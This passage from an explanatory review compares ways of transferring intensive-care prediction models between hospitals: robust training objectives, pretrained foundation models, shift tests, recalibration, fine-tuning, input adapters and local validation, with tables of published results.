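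Errors can differ between data sets for harmless reasons, yet the penalty still applies. The study's error measure, cross-entropy, depends on how common the event is. A model that gives everyone the correct average risk has a cross-entropy of 0.50 where 20% of patients have the event and 0.67 where 40% do. A model cannot remove this kind of difference by learning clinical relationships more accurately, but it can shrink the penalty by predicting less accurately where prediction is easy.

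Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) takes a milder approach. It gives each database a weight $q_e$. At every training step, it multiplies that weight by $e^{\eta L_e}$, where $L_e$ is the error on that database, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Databases with larger errors gradually count for more. If three databases started with equal weights and their errors stayed at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, with $\eta$ = 0.1, their weights would be 9%, 24% and 67% after 100 steps.

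Rockenschaub and colleagues tested three more methods. Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalizes differences between databases in the network's internal activity. Fishr does the same for the gradients, which are used to adjust the network's weights during training. Meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG) repeatedly treats some of the training databases as if they were new hospitals and favors weight adjustments that also improve predictions on them. The table gives AUROCs for kidney injury. The target database was always left out of training.

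| Training method | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx achieved the largest gain in the study, 0.071 on HiRID, but lost 0.148 on eICU. Averaged over all three outcomes, VREx was 0.038 worse than ordinary pooling and GroupDRO was 0.001 better. GroupDRO was the only method that was never significantly worse, and it was significantly better in 2 of 12 tests. This is weak evidence, because the study made 60 comparisons, each based on five training runs, and a few would probably have passed its lenient threshold by chance.

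Ordinary pooling failed on HiRID, but three of the five methods did better there, perhaps by making the network rely less on a cue such as urine output that works differently in Bern. The same methods did badly elsewhere, and a hospital with no outcome data of its own couldn't tell whether they would help.

These methods also have only three training databases, and a variance estimated from three numbers is a poor guide to how hospitals differ in general. Rockenschaub and colleagues think more sources might help. They also point out that ordinary pooling improves with more hospitals, because a new hospital is then more likely to resemble one in the training data. If so, pooling may leave little for the special objectives to correct by the time there are enough hospitals for them to work properly.

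### Harmonizing treatments

Rockenschaub and colleagues left out drugs and procedures. This keeps some local treatment habits out of the model's inputs, but without data on blood-pressure drugs, a model may classify a heavily supported patient as stable. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, included treatments in a collection of nine data sets with over 600,000 stays. Besides the databases already described, the collection includes SICdb from Salzburg in Austria, two Chinese intensive-care data sets, and emergency-department records from the Boston hospital where MIMIC was collected.

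They harmonized the treatment data by matching each hospital's item codes to shared concepts. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, has 64 codes across the nine data sets, and antibiotics have 1,173. For the most important drugs, they converted doses to rates in a common unit, such as micrograms per minute. For the others, they recorded only whether the patient received a drug of that type.

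When a treatment is missing from the record, they assume the patient didn't receive it. This is reasonable within a hospital that records the treatment, but it can mislead a model used across hospitals. For example, their mapping includes no codes for red-cell transfusions in SICdb, so its Salzburg patients appear never to have received one. They also don't report results for their models without the treatment inputs, so the results don't show how much those inputs improved transfer.

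The models predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, respiratory failure and general deterioration within 24 hours, and kidney failure within 48 hours. The best model was LightGBM, a boosted-tree model similar to XGBoost. It received summaries of the last 8, 24 and 72 hours, such as the mean, slope and extremes of each measurement. The table averages AUROC over the four tasks, or over the two available for Zigong. The third column gives the best result from any model trained on one other data set.

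| Target | LightGBM, trained on target | Best single source | LightGBM, all others pooled | Recurrent network, all others pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.910 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| eICU | 0.903 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| HiRID | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.877 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.928 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.903 |
| SICdb | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| PICdb (Chinese children) | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.759 | 0.708 |
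| Zigong (Chinese adults) | 0.929 | 0.821 | 0.807 | 0.781 |

For the five American and European targets, the pooled LightGBM model scored on average only 0.022 below the local one. Across their 20 combinations of target and task, it beat the model trained on the best single source in 9, lost in 9 and tied in 2. This is a strong result because Burger and colleagues chose the best single source by its performance on the target, which a real hospital couldn't do. It also agrees with what Rockenschaub and colleagues found for different outcomes.

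LightGBM beat the recurrent network in 16 of those 20 combinations. Any new pretrained network therefore has to be compared with boosted trees and good hand-made summaries, because comparing it only with other neural networks would overstate its performance.

Pooling helped much less on the Chinese data sets, PICdb and Zigong. PICdb covers children with an average age under one year, while the rest of the pool is almost entirely adults. Zigong's largest gap, from 0.922 to 0.724 for general deterioration, may partly be a labeling problem. In the other data sets, the share of stays labeled with deterioration is within about five percentage points of the death rate. In Zigong, 43% of stays have that label but the death rate is 5.8%, so the label there probably measures something else.

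Including Zigong's patients in the pool didn't solve this. LightGBM scored 0.922 for predicting deterioration at Zigong when trained on Zigong alone, and 0.803 when trained on all the data sets. Zigong has only about 2,500 usable stays out of hundreds of thousands, so a single model fitted to all of them mostly learns patterns that hold at other hospitals. Pooling can make a model worse for an unusual hospital, even when that hospital's data are included.

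Burger and colleagues don't say whether they removed MIMIC-III from the training pool when they tested on MIMIC-IV, which overlaps with it. Any leak probably had little effect on the score, since the pooled model did no better on MIMIC-IV than a model trained on eICU alone.

They also pretrained networks on the outcomes in the other data sets and then fine-tuned them on HiRID. The pretrained networks beat the same networks trained from scratch until the local data reached tens of thousands of admissions. Small hospitals would gain the most from this. Boosted trees are again harder to beat, but with about 10,000 local admissions or fewer, the fine-tuned recurrent network matched or beat a LightGBM model trained from scratch.

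### Pretraining without outcome labels

Pooled training needs a label for every outcome at every hospital. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this by having a model predict one part of a patient's record from another. Researchers often call the result a foundation model because they can adapt it to many tasks.

Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) introduced a foundation model called ICareFM in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They trained it on 650,000 patient stays from the United States, Europe and China, with over a billion measurements. Its pretraining task is time-to-event prediction, which means estimating how long it will be until something happens. For example, a model could predict how many hours will pass before a patient's lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L, and the later record would supply the answer. If a new outcome can be described in terms of such events, ICareFM can predict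 it without labeled cases. Burger and colleagues report that it beat conventional machine learning and other recent foundation models, including at hospitals absent from its training data.

The most useful figure for a hospital comes from a later test at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus in Stuttgart, where ICareFM, after adaptation in stages, outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. The test measured local patient equivalence, the number of labeled local patients that a hospital's own model needs to match ICareFM. Johnson and colleagues made the same comparison with their pooled model. Moritz Fuchs, one of ICareFM's developers, summarized the test in the abstract of a talk at CAIM (2026) in Vienna.

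If this result holds up elsewhere, it is far better than what simple pooling has achieved. But the 60,000 figure describes an adapted model, so it doesn't measure zero-shot transfer. If the adaptation used many of the Stuttgart patients, the comparison is between two ways of using local data, and the hospital would still need a large data set to get the benefit. The figure also depends on how good the local models were, because a weak local model needs more patients to match the pretrained one, which makes pretraining look more valuable.

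Smaller pretrained models seem to help mainly when local data are limited. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) pretrained a Bi-Axial Transformer, which models patterns both over time and between variables, on pooled hospital records. They fine-tuned it to predict death in a data set left out of pretraining. It beat networks trained only on labeled data, particularly when there were about 10,000 local examples. That gain is useful for a medium-sized hospital, but it isn't zero-shot transfer, because the model was fine-tuned on local data.

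A model pretrained on sequences of clinical events may also transfer better than boosted trees. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reports a study of 122,251 intensive-care hospitalizations at three American health systems, in Chicago and Boston. The researchers converted all the records to a common format and trained generative models to predict how each record's sequence of events continues. Across 12 prediction tasks, these models had the highest average performance both within and between health systems. Their performance also fell less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, when they were applied to a different health system.

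This differs from the results of Burger and colleagues, where LightGBM transferred best. The two studies used different networks and different forms of the data, and the networks in the earlier benchmark's main tests had no self-supervised pretraining. The LightGBM models may also have differed in quality. Much of LightGBM's performance in the benchmark came from the hand-made summaries, and its average score on held-out data sets was lower when its only input was the last measurement of each variable.

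Other developers are trying to make pretraining work with irregular records. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, pretrained a model on medical time series because general-purpose forecasting models handle uneven gaps between measurements poorly. A language model can also summarize a patient's measurements in a short text, which a second model converts into a fixed-length list of numbers. The summary can describe a falling blood pressure in the same words whatever codes and intervals the hospital uses. However, it may omit a detail that a predictor needs, or the language model may describe similar patients differently when their charts look different.

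Pucher, Dada and colleagues (2026), in *Can one model fit all?*, note that the real-world performance of medical forecasting models of this kind remains underexplored. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, published in *Critical Care Medicine* in January 2026, is more skeptical. It points out that of the hundreds of machine-learning models published for decision support in intensive care, hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and even fewer have gone through rigorous clinical trials.

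## What can a hospital do with a little data of its own?

A hospital's options depend mainly on how many outcomes it has recorded. With none, it can check whether its patients look different from those the model was trained on. With a few dozen events, it can roughly correct predicted risks that are too high or too low overall. Improving how the model ranks patients usually takes more data. A hospital with tens of thousands of patients may do best to ignore outside data.

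### Checking for shift without outcomes

A two-sample test measures whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on images that they had deliberately altered. The best approach ran each image through an already trained classifier and compared the classifier's outputs instead of the images themselves. A hospital can do the same with a model's predicted risks, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

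1. Run the model on $n$ held-out source patients and $m$ of the hospital's own, with one prediction per patient, because the test assumes independent values.
2. For every risk level $z$, compute the share of each group with a predicted risk of at most $z$. Call these shares $F_S(z)$ and $F_T(z)$.
3. Find the largest gap between them, $Z = \max_z |F_S(z) - F_T(z)|$.
4. Compare $Z$ with $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$, which it would exceed only about 5% of the time if the groups did not differ.

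Suppose 60% of source patients and 45% of the hospital's own have a predicted risk of at most 10%. The gap is 15 percentage points, which exceeds the 8.6-point threshold for detecting a shift with 500 patients in each group. The source hospital needs to share only a list of predicted risks, not its patient records.

The hospital can also test each input separately to find which ones have changed. With 52 inputs, two or three would appear to have changed at the 5% level just by chance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.1%.

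A detected shift does not always harm performance. With 10,000 patients in each group, a gap of 2 points is enough to trigger the test, but may be too small to matter. Even a large shift lowers accuracy only if the model gets a larger share of the new patients wrong. If a hospital does far more routine surgery than the source did, most of its inputs will look different, but many of the extra patients are low-risk and easy to predict.

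*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, describes four real data sets, including one on diabetes readmissions, in which the data shifted but the models' accuracy did not meaningfully fall. Five standard detectors picked up the shift in all four with an AUROC of at least 0.9. A test for shifts in the inputs can also miss harmful changes that leave the inputs unchanged, such as a different labeling rule.

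A hospital can use a few patient outcomes to help distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source patients from target patients, then checking the outcomes of the target patients it identifies most confidently. If the clinical predictor is wrong about many of them, the shift is probably harmful. Staff could review 50 such charts in a few days. But these patients differ most from the source patients, so the check may understate the predictor's accuracy for the hospital's other patients.

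Some methods adapt the model itself without outcome labels. In test-time training, a model learns a second task that needs no such labels alongside the main one. When a new patient arrives, the model adjusts itself on the second task before making its prediction. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) applies this to hospital records and notes that little earlier work has done so. The approach may help with unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot learn that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

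### Recalibration with a few outcomes

Recalibration converts each predicted risk $p$ into a corrected risk $p'$ with two numbers fitted to local outcomes, an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The intercept raises or lowers all the risks, and a slope below 1 makes them less extreme. With $a = -1$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, a risk of 10% becomes 6%, 50% becomes 27% and 90% becomes 68%. If the only change is that the event has become rarer, the slope is 1 and the formula reduces to the Bayes correction. A fall in the event rate from 20% to 5% then gives an intercept of about −1.56.

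Fitting two numbers takes far less data than fitting a whole model. If the event is rare and the hospital fits only the intercept, the standard error of $a$ is roughly one over the square root of the number of events. With 25 events, the corrected risks could still be about a third too low or half too high overall. With 100 events, they could be about 20% too low or too high.

Recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the readmission network would still have an AUROC of 0.52 in Düsseldorf. It also gives patients with the same original risk the same corrected risk, so it can't correct errors that affect only some of them, such as those the new hospital treats late.

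*Against reflexive recalibration* argues for finding the cause of poor calibration before correcting it. It cites a model that overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care patients in a multinational study, possibly because of differences in admission policies and sedation. A hospital that recalibrated such a model without knowing the cause might not realize that it would have to recalibrate again whenever it changed how it sedates patients.

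### Fine-tuning on dozens of patients

A hospital has to retrain at least part of the model to change the ranking. Liu, Ramnarayan and colleagues (2025) tested this on two intensive care units for children in *Contrastive Representation Learning Helps Cross-Institutional Knowledge Transfer*. The source was a general unit with 1,883 episodes of mechanical ventilation, and the target was a heart unit with 1,932. Heart disease was the main diagnosis in 1.6% of episodes in the general unit and 84.8% in the heart unit, where the children were also younger.

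The models made two kinds of prediction from 37 variables recorded hourly. When staff planned to remove a child's breathing tube, one model estimated the risk that the child would need it back within 48 hours, which happened in about 10% of cases. The other estimated throughout the episode whether the child could successfully come off the ventilator in the next 12 hours.

Liu and colleagues also pretrained a network on data from the general unit with contrastive predictive coding. The network summarizes a child's record so far and learns to pick out that child's real future state from among alternatives. They drew the alternatives mostly from children at a similar stage of recovery, because very different patients are so easy to tell apart that the network would learn little from them. The table gives AUROCs in the heart unit.

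| Model | Tube needed again, all local data | Tube needed again, 5% | Ready to come off, all local data | Ready to come off, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-unit model, unchanged | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Trained only on the heart unit | 0.785 | 0.716 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| General-unit model, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.856 | 0.785 |
| Contrastive pretraining, all layers fine-tuned | 0.788 | 0.736 | 0.852 | 0.797 |
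| Contrastive pretraining, only the final part fitted | 0.738 | 0.510 | 0.813 | 0.748 |

The unchanged model kept 73% of the local model's advantage over chance on the first task and 84% on the second, so Liu and colleagues seem too harsh in calling direct transfer ineffective. They suggest that patterns of gradual recovery carry over better than decisions made at one moment, which depend on each unit's own thresholds. The amount of training data may also explain part of the difference, since the second task has many labeled hours per child and the first has one label per child.

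With all the local data, pretraining made almost no difference. With 5% of it, probably about 60 episodes and 6 failed removals, the pretrained network beat the local one by 0.020 on the first task. That is less than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.05. On the second task, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.797, slightly below the 0.801 of the model trained without any heart patients. A hospital with so little data might do as well to use the borrowed model without fine-tuning it.

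Fine-tuning would be even harder in practice. Liu and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings on a separate 15% of the heart unit's data, which contained several times as many episodes as the 5% used for training. A hospital with 60 episodes would have none left for choosing these settings.

*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make these choices using data from the same few patients. It builds many versions of a model, which differ in the pretrained network they start from, how much of it they update and which inputs they use. It cross-validates every version on the local patients and combines the versions into a weighted average. If there is too little evidence to prefer any of them, it uses a default.

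Wang and colleagues pretrained the networks on bedside waveforms from MIMIC-III and adapted them to ALOTT, a database from another hospital's ICU, with 64 patients per task. Over six tasks, such as recognizing dangerous heart rhythms, the average AUROC was 0.548 when they trained only a new final layer, 0.655 when they fine-tuned the whole network and 0.701 with AutoAdapt. As in the ventilation study, updating the whole network beat freezing most of it. AutoAdapt's advantage may be somewhat inflated, since they used ALOTT to develop the method. Half of the 64 patients had the event being predicted, so a hospital where 10% of patients have it would need to follow about 320 to find the same 32 cases.

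The results on MIMIC-IV look too good to rely on. With only one to six positive patients for adaptation, AutoAdapt averaged 0.877 over six tasks, while no other method averaged above 0.585. Wang and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV for development, and some of its patients may be in the pretraining data.

### When outside data stop helping

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) measures how many local patients' records a hospital needs to replace outside data. The study used data on 400,000 patients from nine ICU databases to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury, and future levels of lactate and creatinine.

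Their outside models use anchor regression, which penalizes a model for being too high or too low on average in any one database. If $r_i$ is the error for observation $i$, and database $e$ has $n_e$ observations with an average error of $\bar r_e$, training minimizes

$$\sum_e \Bigl[\sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Bigr].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares, and larger values penalize these average errors more. The idea is that a relation that holds everywhere, such as the effect of a drug on blood pressure, shouldn't leave a systematic error in one hospital. Because positive and negative errors cancel in $\bar r_e$, a database that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily add to the penalty, as it can in VREx.

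The gains were small. In the boosted-tree version, the squared error for creatinine fell by about 1% on four of the targets and 3% on PICdb, the Chinese children's database. For some targets, though, matching even that gain would take about twice as many local patients. Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult, because cross-validation between the training databases tended to give values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals.

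Londschien and colleagues adapt the boosted trees to a new hospital by keeping every split and updating only the values at the ends of the branches. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the one that best fits the local patients. Branches that no local patient reaches keep their old values. Updating only the values requires fewer patients than relearning the splits.

They then compared three models as the number of local patients grew. With very few patients, the unchanged outside model was best. With more, the adapted model was best, and eventually a model trained only on local patients matched or beat it. For MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. Outside data stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Some of the upper figures are extrapolations, since AmsterdamUMCdb,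 for example, has only about 17,000 patients for training.

These ranges fit the eICU hospital where 2,400 local patients were not enough to match a pooled model. But for predicting lactate or creatinine in PICdb, the outside data helped only about as much as data from 100 local patients. A children's hospital may therefore do better with its own small data set than with data from several hundred thousand adults. The counts include patients who did not have the event, so a hospital where the event is rare would probably need more patients.

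### Adapting the inputs instead of the model

Some hospitals can't retrain a model even if they have the data, because the vendor doesn't provide access to its weights or because regulators approved a fixed version. *Adapt the Data, Not the Model* (Gotfrid, Aran and colleagues, 2026) leaves the predictor unchanged and puts a second network, InputAdapter, in front of it. The adapter rewrites each patient's record, and the frozen predictor uses the rewritten version. During training, the prediction error passes back through the predictor, but only the adapter's weights change. The adapter can optionally look up similar patients from the source dataset.

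The table shows results for a predictor trained on MIMIC-IV and applied to eICU.

| Outcome | Frozen predictor | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, AUROC | 0.716 | 0.763 |
| Death, AUROC | 0.808 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, AUROC | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| Length of stay, average error | 42.5 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Kidney function, average error | 0.403 mg/dL | 0.287 mg/dL |

In four of five tasks on both eICU and HiRID, the adapted predictor beat a network of the same type trained on the target data, according to *Adapt the Data, Not the Model*. Removing all source data from the adapter's training reduced performance only slightly. The AUROC gains on eICU were 0.039 to 0.050 without source data and 0.047 to 0.052 with it.

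The frozen predictor's AUROC for kidney injury fell by 0.145 when it was moved to HiRID, a loss that Gotfrid and colleagues stress. Only 0.058 of that fall is a transfer gap, meaning the difference between the frozen predictor and a locally trained network. The adapter raised the AUROC by 0.075, which put it 0.017 above the local network.

The adapter may work by making one hospital's records resemble another's. In support of this, an adapter trained with one frozen network kept 53% to 103% of its gain when the researchers attached it to two other types of network. But because the adapter trains on outcomes, it could be doing much of the predicting itself. If it learned to lower the recorded blood pressure of patients it predicts will die, any sensible mortality model would give them a higher risk.

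Gotfrid and colleagues say that any change to an approved model's weights triggers a new approval cycle, and that an adapter avoids this because it leaves the certified predictor unchanged. But an uncertified adapter can change a patient's predicted risk as much as retraining would, so a regulator would have good reason to review the adapter and predictor together. American regulators can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, so retraining doesn't always require a new review.

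The method also needs local outcomes. eICU and HiRID supply tens of thousands of labeled stays, so these results are a poor guide to what a hospital with 60 patients could achieve. The comparison with test-time methods such as TENT is also uneven, because those methods use no outcomes from the target.

### Forgetting the first hospital

Fine-tuning can make a model worse for the patients it originally served. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports this for models that detect a collapsed lung on medical images. Retraining at new sites raised the AUROC there by as much as 0.23, but performance at the original site fell significantly.

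King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, measured forgetting in intensive care. They trained networks on MIMIC-III, continued training on one of four American regions in eICU, and averaged the scores on both. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two remedies. Replay mixes some of the original patients into the new training data. Elastic weight consolidation instead adds a penalty to the new training error,

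$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value after training in Boston and $F_i$ estimates how much the predictions there depend on it. Weights that matter little in Boston can change freely.

The model recognized 25 diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.763 in Boston before it was moved to a new region. After ordinary fine-tuning, its average AUROC over Boston and the new region was 0.66 to 0.68. Combining both remedies raised that average to between 0.72 and 0.74. For predicting death in hospital, the remedies raised the average by only 0.014 to 0.024. For predicting death within the next 24 hours, the combination did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in two of the four regions.

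Part of the forgetting in the diagnosis task probably comes from differences in record keeping. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, appears in 32% of the MIMIC-III stays and only 1% to 4% of those in the eICU regions. The disease's prevalence can't differ that much between American hospitals, so the model presumably had to learn a new way of recording diagnoses.

A hospital that fine-tunes its own copy of a model doesn't need that copy to keep performing well in Boston. Forgetting is a problem mainly when a vendor maintains one model for all its customers, or when the original data taught the model about rare conditions that the new hospital hasn't seen yet. King and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies also require the first hospital to share some patient records. For elastic weight consolidation this seems avoidable, since the first hospital could compute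 the values of $F_i$ itself and share only those.

### Should every hospital validate the model itself?

Whichever option a hospital chooses, someone has to check the result. Researchers usually test a model once on outside data, and hospitals treat a good score as evidence that the model will work for them too. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a mistake. Researchers tend to choose outside data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. A model that depends on how a hospital delivers care shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. Youssef and colleagues write that one would have to ask how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

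They propose that every hospital test a model on its own past records before using it. The hospital would then run the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without acting on them, and fine-tune it on the data collected. It would repeat the tests for as long as it used the model, since patients and practices change. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, likewise argue that a good result in one place is not enough to validate a model.

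The main difficulty is that small hospitals don't have enough events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe the usual rules of thumb as at least 100 events and 100 patients without the event, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. They consider these rules too crude. For a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, they calculate that measuring the AUROC to within about 0.05 takes 149 events and measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 408.

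Results from smaller tests can be badly misleading. Riley and colleagues simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients with about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%. *Validation in prediction research* concludes that when the sample is too small for independent validation, researchers should use all the data to develop the model and estimate its performance with cross-validation.

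A hospital with 500 ICU stays a year, 5% of them with sepsis, would have 25 sepsis cases a year, so it would need four years to collect 100 cases and sixteen to collect 408. By then its patients and record system would probably have changed, and repeated testing is supposed to detect those changes. If 100 events give a margin of about ±0.05 for an AUROC of 0.8, 25 events give about ±0.10. Most of the transfer gaps between hospitals are smaller than that, so a yearly test could neither confirm nor rule them out.

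Even with a margin of 0.10, the yearly test can tell a model that works from one that has failed completely, as the readmission network did in Düsseldorf. Small hospitals could also pool their results with those of similar hospitals to detect smaller losses.
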